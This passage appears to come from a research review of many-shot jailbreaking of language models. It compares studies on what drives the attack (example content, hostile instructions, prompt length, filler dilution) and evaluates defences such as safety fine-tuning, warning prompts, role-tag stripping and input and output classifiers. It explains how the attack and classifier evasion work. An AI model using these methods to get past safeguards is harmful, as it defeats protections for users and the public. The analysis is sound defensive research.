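The full results, in Kim and colleagues' appendix, are more mixed than that conclusion suggests. Llama 3.1 70B supports it best, because the number of examples alone did not predict how often the model complied. At one prompt length, it complied with 88% of the requests when the prompt held a few long pairs, 85% with four times as many pairs and 80% with sixteen times as many. When every prompt held 128 harmful pairs, its rate was 4%, 68% or 88%, depending on the size of the pairs.

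Length alone doesn't predict success either. At another prompt length, the same comparison gave success rates of 6%, 2% and 68%, with the highest rate coming from the prompt with the most pairs. Kim and colleagues say that the number of pairs only changes the point at which success starts to decline. They may be right, but a change that raises success from 2% to 68% at the same length is hard to treat as secondary.

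The content of the examples also mattered in some cases. Kim and colleagues write that harmless examples worked better than harmful ones on the Llama models at every length, but at one length the 70B model complied with 85% of requests after harmful examples and 33% after harmless ones. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the highest compliance rate was 23% after meaningless question-and-answer pairs and 87% after harmful pairs.

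The topic of the examples seemed to make no consistent difference, which contradicts Anthropic's finding that a long run of discrimination examples failed where a varied set succeeded. Yet at one prompt length, discrimination examples got Llama 3.1 70B to comply with 43% of requests, while each of the five other topics got between 78% and 100%. Discrimination was also the weakest topic at that length on Qwen 2.5 14B, with 32% compliance compared with 57% to 72% for the others. These results are consistent with Anthropic's finding but don't replicate it.

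Kim and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with its safety filters off, using prompts that held 512 examples. The model gave harmful answers to 31% of requests when the examples were harmful and varied, 3% when one harmless example was repeated, and 1% when one harmful example was repeated. If length were the main cause, these rates should have been much closer together.

All these figures come from the same 50 requests, so each request counts for 2 percentage points, and a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Putting the examples in five different orders doesn't reduce that uncertainty, because the requests stay the same. The gap between 10% and 22% could therefore be partly luck, but the gap between 2% and 68% is too large for luck to explain.

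### Why the results differ from Anthropic's

The biggest difference is probably the instruction at the top of the prompt. In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues used an instruction hostile to the model's safety rules. Anthropic's basic attack has no such instruction and relies on the invented exchanges.

They also tried harmful examples with an ordinary instruction to be a helpful chatbot, and the models mostly resisted. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B gave no harmful answers after any number of examples, and Qwen 2.5 72B never went above about 4%. Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B reached 22%, 78% and 92%, respectively, at one length each, but stayed at or below 10% at every other length.

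They tested harmless and meaningless text only with the hostile instruction. Their results therefore show that filler can help a hostile instruction to work, but not that filler alone makes a model drop its refusals. The extra text clearly increased success, since the instruction without any examples got harmful answers to no more than about 10% of requests on five of the six models. The instruction might also explain why success often fell as the prompts grew longer. It stood at the top and the request at the end, so each added example moved them further apart and may have weakened the instruction's influence. If this guess is right, the decline was caused by the use of the instruction and not by many-shot jailbreaking itself.

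The examples also came from different places. Kim and colleagues took most of theirs from public collections of harmful questions and answers, which the developers of Llama and Qwen may have used in safety training, perhaps with refusals in place of the harmful answers. Anthropic generated new ones, and even its HarmBench test used examples from data published in 2024, after the release of Claude 2.0. Kim and colleagues suggest this difference may explain why they disagree with Anthropic over topics, and ask whether examples have to be new to the model to work.

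Ma and colleagues' results fit this idea. In their tests, Llama 3.1 8B complied with up to 45% of requests after newly generated examples, but it complied with none in Kim and colleagues' test, which used an ordinary instruction and public examples. The comparison is only suggestive, because Ma and colleagues allowed three attempts at each request and used a different set of requests and a different judge. But those differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

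The two teams also used different measures, with Anthropic tracking the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer and Kim and colleagues counting harmful replies. When Kim and colleagues measured both in a side test on Llama 3.1 8B, the negative log-likelihood fell steadily as they added examples, much as it had in Anthropic's experiments, but the success rate stayed close to zero at most lengths. They argued that this was a reason not to rely on the negative log-likelihood, which they said tends to fall as the context gets longer anyway.

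The objection is fair, but the test also shows that the trend Anthropic described appeared in a model that kept refusing. On Claude 2.0 the counted success rate rose too, so the choice of measure doesn't account for the 2024 results.

Differences between the models may matter just as much. Claude 2.0 came out before Anthropic announced the attack, whereas Meta had trained Llama 3.1 against it. A model with that training may have learned to treat a long run of harmful dialogue as a sign of an attack, but not a long run of harmless questions or meaningless text. That would help explain why harmless text did better on the Llama models.

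Kim and colleagues found support for this when they tested the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had not yet trained to follow instructions. Harmful examples raised the attack's success rate on the base model and harmless ones did not, as expected if the model learns from the examples. In the finished model, harmful examples were less effective than in the base model and harmless ones were more effective. The comparison doesn't show which stage of Meta's training caused the reversal.

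### What each explanation predicts

A test could distinguish the two explanations by changing the prompt's content but not its length, or its length but not its examples.

| Change to the prompt | If the examples teach compliance | If length weakens refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the harmful examples with harmless text of the same length | The attack fails | The attack works about as well |
| Shuffle the answers so that they no longer fit their questions | The attack probably gets weaker | No change |
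| Keep the same examples and add harmless text | Little change | The attack gets stronger |

#### Harmless filler

Ordinary prose is a better control for length than a long list of harmless questions and answers, because prose contains no assistant to copy. In the list, the assistant always answers, and a model could learn from this to answer everything, including the harmful request at the end. A rise in compliance could then come from either the length or the examples. Kim and colleagues did use prose, and the attack worked well with it on the Llama 3.1 models, but again only together with the hostile instruction.

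As part of its work on defences, Anthropic built prompts from all four combinations of harmless or harmful questions with harmless or harmful answers. It could have used these to test whether a long series of harmless answers makes a harmful one more likely, but it didn't report such a result. For each combination, it measured only how likely the model was to give the same kind of answer as the examples.

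Sihui Dai and Mann Patel took up this question in 2026 in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* In their tests of four models, harmless and harmful examples had different effects, and harmless ones raised compliance with harmful requests on some models and lowered it on others. The two kinds should have had the same effect if only length mattered, or if models learned only a general habit of answering.

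Dai and Patel attribute the difference between models to preference optimisation, the training on comparisons of better and worse answers. This training prevents harmless examples from increasing harmful compliance. That seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that harmless examples worked better on the finished Llama 3.1 8B than on the base model. Instruction training may create the weakness and preference optimisation may then remove it, but the hostile instruction could also have caused the discrepancy.

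The 2024 insult test is harder to explain by length. About eight short exchanges were enough to make Claude 2.0 answer harmless questions with abuse. That prompt was short, and weaker refusals can't explain abusive answers to harmless questions. Length might still affect how readily a model complies with dangerous requests, but it can't account for all the effects of invented dialogues.

#### Shuffled answers

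Suppose a researcher randomly shuffles the answers to the harmful questions in a many-shot prompt, so that a question about fraud gets an answer about weapons. The words and the length stay the same, but the exchanges no longer show an assistant doing what someone asked. If the attack became weaker, length couldn't explain the drop. If it worked as well as before, the result would be less informative, because the model might still learn that nobody refuses in this conversation.

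Neither Anthropic nor Kim and colleagues reported such a test. Kim and colleagues did shuffle whole pairs, which usually changed the success rate by only a few points. Both explanations predict this, because one random order of harmful examples is much like another.

Dai and Patel found that when a prompt mixes harmless and harmful examples, their order matters a great deal, and the most recent examples have the most influence. Reordering the examples doesn't change the prompt's length, so length can't explain this effect.

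#### More text, the same examples

Kim and colleagues came closest to this test when they compared prompts with 128 short, medium or long harmful pairs. The success rate varied widely, but it didn't rise steadily with length on every model, as it should have if the length explanation were right. The long pairs also used different answers, so content changed along with length. The flattening that Ma and colleagues found on small models doesn't settle the question either, because their prompts gained examples and length together.

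*When Refusals Fail* (2025) reports that padding the prompts of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps, shifted their refusal rates unpredictably. Some models refused significantly more often after a certain amount of padding. The agents also became much worse at their tasks by about 100,000 tokens, even when their context windows held more than a million. This may help explain why Kim and colleagues' success rates fell on some models as the prompts grew, since a model that loses track of a long prompt may also fail to follow the attack.

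*LongGuard* (2026) tests safety classifiers, not chat models' own refusals, and separates the effect of length from that of dilution, the shrinking share of a prompt that the harmful part takes up. When harmless text filled the prompt around an unsafe passage, the share of unsafe prompts that the classifiers caught fell from 76% at about 250 tokens to 25% at 32,000. When repeated copies of the unsafe passage filled the prompt instead, the share fell only from about 85% to about 68%. Dilution therefore reduced detection more than length alone did.

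If chat models behave similarly, Anthropic and Kim et al. may have studied two different weaknesses. Harmless filler could dilute a harmful request and make it easier to overlook. Dilution can't explain why an ordinary many-shot prompt works, because nearly all of that prompt is harmful. This explanation fits both sets of results, although nobody has shown that refusals fail in the same way as classifiers.

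#### Inside the model

Kejia Chen and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' internal activity in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026). They recorded how Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B represented one harmful request after 1 to 16 harmful examples, and plotted the results on a map they had drawn from separate harmful and harmless prompts. After one example, the request lay among the harmful prompts. It moved closer to the harmless ones at each step, and after 16 examples it lay entirely on their side.

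Chen and colleagues interpret this as a cumulative effect, with each example adding a small push in the same direction. Their mathematical argument that the examples act like small training steps is an approximation that omits the higher-order terms. It shows that the examples could have this effect, but it doesn't rule out an effect of length.

The shift in the map also doesn't always lead to harmful answers. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the same two models complied with only 16% and 7% of requests after 16 examples, even with three attempts per request. Those tests used different examples and requests, but a request that has moved entirely to the harmless side of the map should presumably get an answer more often than that. Either the map misses part of what makes these models refuse, or the shift is only one of several conditions for a harmful answer.

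The prompts in this experiment also grew longer with every example. To rule out length as the cause, researchers would need the same map for harmless examples and for plain prose of equal length. If only the harmful examples moved the request, that would be good evidence that the examples, rather than the length, cause the shift.

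## Defences from 2024 to 2026 and how well they worked

The simplest defence is a shorter context window. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that this would prevent the attack entirely, but rejected the idea because customers would lose the benefits of long inputs. It looked for a defence that didn't shorten the window, and much of that work went into training.

### Anthropic's training experiments

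Anthropic's researchers examined whether more ordinary safety training would solve the problem. They took copies of a model from several points in supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and measured how fast the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer fell as they added shots. They tested both kinds of training on the insult questions, and reinforcement learning on deceptive requests as well.

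As Anthropic reports, more training raised the intercept of the power law and left the exponent about the same. The harmful answer started out less likely, but additional shots brought it closer at the same pace as before. (One caption in the paper says that training lowers the intercept. The main text must be right, because a less likely answer has a higher negative log-likelihood.)

On the made-up curve with C = 8, an exponent of 0.5 and no floor, the harmful answer reaches a typical probability of 37% at 64 shots, and doubling C moves that point to 256. In general, the number of shots that brings the negative log-likelihood down to a value v is

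shots = (C / v)^(1/α),

so with an exponent of 0.5 every doubling of C multiplies the number by four. The table continues the example, using the earlier estimate of 273 tokens per shot.

| C | Shots needed for 37% | Approximate length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 17,000 |
| 16 | 256 | 70,000 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 280,000 |
| 64 | 4,096 | 1,120,000 |

Doubling C four times would make the attacker's prompt 256 times as long. Context windows grew by nearly that factor between the start of 2023 and February 2024.

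The delay can still be useful. The smaller the exponent, the more a given rise in C increases the number of shots needed. If the exponent for malicious requests on Claude 2.0 was around 0.08, as a rough reading of Anthropic's chart suggests, a 10% rise in C would more than triple that number. Anthropic accepted that a higher intercept might be enough for a model whose context window stays limited, but doubted that this would last, because combining the attack with other jailbreaks can lower the intercept again.

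Reinforcement learning can concentrate a model's probability on its most likely answers, which makes all unusual answers less likely without making the model any safer. The researchers also tested whether this explained part of the rise by adjusting the temperature on the insult questions. Temperature controls how evenly the model's probabilities are spread. The best setting lowered the curve a little, but by much less than reinforcement learning had raised it.

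#### Training on the attack itself

Next, the researchers put many-shot prompts into the training data. The invented questions, the invented answers and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, which made eight combinations. The final answer was always good. They wanted the model to learn to behave well whatever the examples showed, without losing its ability to handle long inputs. The training prompts held 1 to 10 invented exchanges, and the test prompts held up to 30.

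After as much as a billion tokens of this training, the intercept had risen but the exponent had hardly changed. Harmful examples in the prompt still made a harmful answer more likely, but additional examples of good behaviour no longer made a good answer more likely, apparently because the model already gave one without them.

Reinforcement learning did no better. The researchers started from a version of Claude Instant, a smaller and faster model than Claude 2.0, that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. They replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with many-shot prompts of up to 10 exchanges, so that the preference model would penalise the harmful replies the attack produced. The intercept rose again and the exponent did not change, even when many-shot prompts made up half of the training prompts.

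Anthropic wrote in its announcement that training the model to refuse such prompts "merely delayed the jailbreak". The researchers concluded in the paper that a lasting fix would have to lower the exponent or raise the floor K, and they saw no significant change in either. They didn't rule out that a substantially different kind of training could work, but expected it to be hard to do without damaging the model in other ways.

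### Refusal examples and warnings

Changing the prompt worked better than changing the model. Anthropic tried two ways of doing it on Claude 2.0.

One defence, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023, puts examples of refusals at the start of the prompt. Anthropic used 20 harmful questions with refusals that Claude 2.0 had given. The other, which Anthropic calls the Cautionary Warning Defense, puts a warning paragraph before the user's text and a one-sentence reminder after it. The warning states that the question may be a trick and that the model is free to refuse, but also that the question may be harmless.

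With 205 shots, the attack succeeded 61% of the time against the undefended model. The refusal examples cut this to 54%, and the warning cut it to 2%, or about five harmful answers to 256 questions. The pattern was similar with shorter prompts.

The paper's main text describes this as a test on deceptive requests, but an appendix says the 256 questions came from all the categories. The appendix is probably right, because the 61% here is much closer to the overall result of Anthropic's main experiment. In that experiment, the attack succeeded on 73% of deceptive requests at 205 shots and on 59% across the four categories.

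The weak result for refusal examples isn't very surprising. There were 20 of them against 205 compliant answers, and they came at the start of the prompt, far from the real request. Dai and Patel later found that the most recent examples have the most influence. A developer could add more refusals, but Anthropic considered a defence that must grow with the attack impractical. The warning may work better partly because the reminder comes last, however many invented exchanges precede it.

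Anthropic didn't measure how much the warning reduces the model's usefulness, and the reduction could be considerable. The warning would suggest that every harmless question might be a trick, and a model that gave this too much weight might start refusing a nurse's question about overdoses or a novelist's about poison. The test also used the plain attack, without prompts written to get around a warning. The 2% figure therefore shows that changing the prompt can stop the published version of the attack, which is what the researchers said they wanted to find out before doing more expensive tests.

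Anthropic had put some defences in place by the time of the announcement but didn't say exactly which. It mentioned methods that classify a prompt and then modify it, similar to how it identified election questions and offered extra context. Such a system could add a warning only to suspicious prompts, without affecting most users.

### Meta's training of Llama 3

Meta reported more success with training than Anthropic had. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the company fine-tuned its models on examples of safe responses to prompts that contained demonstrations of unsafe behaviour. Meta wrote that this neutralised the attack even at 256 shots, with little or no effect on wrongful refusals or most measures of helpfulness.

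Later tests of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model of the 3.1 family, had less favourable results. With 64 shots, Ma and colleagues got harmful answers to 45% of their requests within three attempts. Ackerman and Panickssery allowed only one attempt, and at 48 shots two AI judges found about 45% of the replies to one set of harmful requests inappropriate. The figure was 29% for a second set, and about 97% when the invented dialogues were full of insults.

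These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that training has neutralised the attack. Many of the safety figures in Meta's paper come from its largest model, which has 405 billion parameters, so the claim may hold better for that model than for one fifty times smaller. Differences in the invented dialogues could also matter. Kim and colleagues found that their public examples failed on Llama 3.1 8B without a hostile instruction, and suggested that Meta might have trained on them. But Ackerman and Panickssery also built their harmful dialogues from public data, so public examples don't always fail.

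Claude 2.0 had shown the same weakness to insults. Four examples made about 42% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies inappropriate.

### Longer training examples and stripped role tags

Ackerman and Panickssery tried to train models to resist many-shot jailbreaking. Panickssery had worked on Anthropic's 2024 paper, which concluded that fine-tuning changes only the intercept.

One defence fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot prompts in which the assistant insults the user over 8 to 65 exchanges or answers harmful questions over 8 to 49. These prompts ended with a new request and a good final answer, so the model learned to break off the pattern. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number puzzles that the model could solve only by learning from examples in the prompt, included to keep the training from damaging the model's normal abilities.

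They combined this with input sanitization, in which the company running the model removes role tags from the user's text. An attacker then has to mark the two invented speakers in some other way. Half of the many-shot training examples used the standard tags and half used substitutes.

The table gives the share of inappropriate replies, averaged over the two judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo. Each figure comes from 100 prompts. The prompts for the third set of requests had 28 shots, and the others had 48.

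| Test | Original model | Original model, tags stripped | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuned model, tags stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as the training data | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Harmful requests, second source | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, third source | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insults | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Fine-tuning almost eliminated the attack, including on two sources of harmful requests not used in the training. On three of the four tests, the likelihood of a harmful answer no longer rose with the number of shots. On the fourth, which shared its source with the training data, it still rose, but less steeply.

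Stripping the tags was enough to stop the harmful dialogues, though not the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this is partly because Llama 3.1 8B is a weak model that can't make sense of unfamiliar speaker labels, which a stronger model probably could. When Anthropic relabelled the speakers in its 2024 test, the attack on Claude 2.0 didn't get weaker. Stripping tags protects only models that run on a company's own servers, since people who run an open model themselves can leave the tags in. The effects of fine-tuning stay with the model, although anyone with the weights can train them away.

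#### Side effects

The fine-tuned model didn't become overcautious. Ackerman and Panickssery gave it 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that sound harmful. It refused at least as many of the harmful requests as the original model did, and significantly fewer of the harmless ones. It also learned a counting task from examples as well as the original model did, which is important because a model could resist many-shot jailbreaking by learning to ignore examples. On MT-Bench, a standard test of conversation, it scored an average of 7.73 out of 10, against 7.85 for the original, a difference too small to be meaningful.

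The training changed how the model writes. In long, friendly conversations, the two judges preferred the original model's replies two to three times as often as the fine-tuned model's, which explained less and used fewer lists. The judges usually preferred the fine-tuned model's refusals, though, because they responded to the particular request and offered an alternative. Ackerman and Panickssery think that more varied harmless examples would fix the change of style, but they didn't try this.

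They abandoned one variant of the training even though it flattened the curves further. This variant also trained the model to predict the invented assistant's harmful answers, which they hoped would help it better distinguish the invented speaker from itself. The model's behaviour in the tests looked good, but they considered the method too dangerous because it might also teach the model to behave badly.

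#### The untested part of the context window

Ackerman and Panickssery stopped at 48 shots because they believed that Llama 3.1 8B has a context window of 8,192 tokens, which was the limit of the original Llama 3. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B with a window of 128,000 tokens, according to *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024), so hundreds more shots would have fitted.

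The mistake affects the paper's main reassurance. On the set that still had a sloping line, Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that the fine-tuned model would begin to give harmful answers at around 256 shots. They thought a prompt that long was impossible because it would take about 32,000 tokens, four times the window they assumed. It would fill only a quarter of the real window, which has room for about 1,000 shots of that size.

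The estimate is shaky and could be too low or too high. It assumes that a model starts to fail when the average negative log-likelihood per token falls to about 1.0. But with the tags stripped, the original model was already slightly below that value at 48 shots, and 99 of its 100 replies were still appropriate. The fine-tuned model might keep resisting far beyond 256 shots, or the trend might bend and it might fail sooner. Ackerman and Panickssery acknowledge that longer attacks could behave differently and suggest that training on longer examples might deal with them.

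#### Why the two training studies disagree

The length of the training examples is one likely reason for the disagreement. Anthropic trained on prompts of up to 10 exchanges and tested on prompts of up to 30, while Ackerman and Panickssery tested almost entirely within the range of lengths they trained on. Both findings could be correct if training flattens the curve only up to roughly the lengths it includes. A developer would then have to train on prompts that fill the whole context window, which is expensive but possible.

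This can't be the whole explanation, though. Anthropic found that the single exponent describing its results barely changed, so harmful examples apparently kept their effect even at the short lengths that the training had covered. Ackerman and Panickssery's explanation is the substitute speaker labels in their training data. They report that without those labels, the fine-tuned model didn't generalise beyond its training set.

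Another difference is that Ackerman and Panickssery started with a finished model that Meta had already trained against the attack, while Anthropic's reinforcement learning experiment started with an unfinished one. A little extra training may have a large effect on a model that already has some resistance. Settling the matter would require training one copy of a model on short prompts and another on long ones, then attacking both with several hundred shots.

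### Input classifiers

An input classifier is a separate model that reads the prompt before the main model answers and blocks it if it looks harmful. It should easily spot the plain many-shot attack, because the harmful exchanges are all in the prompt. The classifier also labels the conversation instead of continuing it, so the invented assistant's compliance gives it much less of a pattern to copy.

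In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) placed the classifier Llama Guard 2 in front of GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The plain many-shot attack had a success rate of zero, but they report this in a short note on their methods and don't say how many prompts or shots they used. Such classifiers are also language models, and an attacker can sometimes mislead them.

For that reason, Peng and colleagues proposed updating the classifier quickly whenever a new attack appears, rather than looking for one that never fails. A language model writes up to 1,000 variations on one observed example of the attack, and the developer trains the classifier on these together with harmless prompts. They tried this on six kinds of jailbreak, including an adapted form of many-shot jailbreaking. After one example of each, the average success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks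 of the same kind, and by a factor of more than 15 on altered versions. For many-shot jailbreaking, the altered version contained more shots.

Using the full set of variations lowered the average success rate across both groups of attacks from 12% to about 1.3%. Peng and colleagues adjusted the updated classifier to refuse about as often as before on the training data, and refusals of real users' harmless questions rose only slightly.

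This approach lets the first few attacks succeed. Peng and colleagues point out that this may be tolerable for insults or minor fraud, but less so when a single answer could do serious damage.

Long prompts can exceed a classifier's input limit. Llama Guard 2 can read only 8,192 tokens, so Peng and colleagues cut the middle out of longer prompts. The cut probably had little effect on their results, because a plain many-shot prompt looks much the same from beginning to end. A company that sells a window of a million tokens needs a classifier that can read all of it, and harmless filler makes its classifications less reliable.

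#### The cost in wrongful refusals

Meta measured the drawbacks of such filters using Llama Guard 3, the successor to Llama Guard 2. It compared the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 with and without the filter on English prompts.

| What the filter checks | Change in harmful answers | Change in wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | −76% | +95% |
| The model's answer | −75% | +25% |
| Both | −86% | +102% |

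These are relative changes. If the model alone wrongly refused 2 harmless requests in 100, a filter on the prompt would raise that to almost 4. Checking the answer instead prevented about as many harmful replies and added only about a quarter as many wrongful refusals, probably because a worrying question often gets a harmless answer, which a filter on the prompt can't take into account.

Meta also released Prompt Guard, a much smaller classifier that detects signs of a jailbreak instead of harmful subjects. On a test set unlike its training data, it caught 97.5% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 3.9% of other prompts. That rate of false alarms would be a nuisance in a product with millions of users, since nearly all of them aren't attempting a jailbreak. Neither set of figures includes a separate result for many-shot prompts.

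### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's best-documented defence since 2024 uses classifiers to check the model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trains them. Training starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the model may and may not discuss. The rules on chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A model without harmlessness training writes examples of allowed and forbidden conversations, and other programs translate them, reword them and disguise them with known jailbreaks. The training data also includes automatically generated attacks, some with long contexts.

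After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate gets too high. Sharma and colleagues write that this mitigates many-shot jailbreaking. The classifier judges what the model has written, so the number of invented exchanges in the prompt shouldn't matter much. The input classifier mainly stops attempts to get around the output classifier, for instance by asking for an answer in code.

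Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 to anyone who could get past it. They invited 405 people to find a single method that would extract answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One report looked like a success until the researchers found that a fault in the surrounding software had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier was triggered.

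The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so the researchers trained a new version against chemical weapons only. They tested it with automated attacks, including kinds it hadn't been trained on. The model refused 14% of these attacks without the classifiers and more than 95% with them. On real traffic to Claude.ai, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing.

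The version that people tested for thousands of hours is not the one with the low overhead. The headline rates pool all the attacks, so they don't show how well many-shot prompts worked. The rules cover only weapons of mass destruction.

The next version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026), dealt with part of this by judging each answer together with the conversation that led to it. The previous generation of output classifiers missed answers that look innocent alone but are harmful as replies to a particular question. Reading whole conversations takes a lot of computation, especially when they are long, so a lighter classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful one. The system also uses simple detectors that read the main model's internal activity. Together, these changes cut the computation to a fortieth of what the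 researchers' own conversation-reading classifier needed without them.

This version refused 0.05% of real traffic. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.38 points, which measured an increase in refusals. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found an attack that produced answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's. Some attacks may have worked on a few of the eight.

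Perez and Sharma's headline results don't separate many-shot prompts from other attacks. Zhu and colleagues' test of Anthropic's biology classifier doesn't supply that separate result, because its only many-shot jailbreak used harmless examples.
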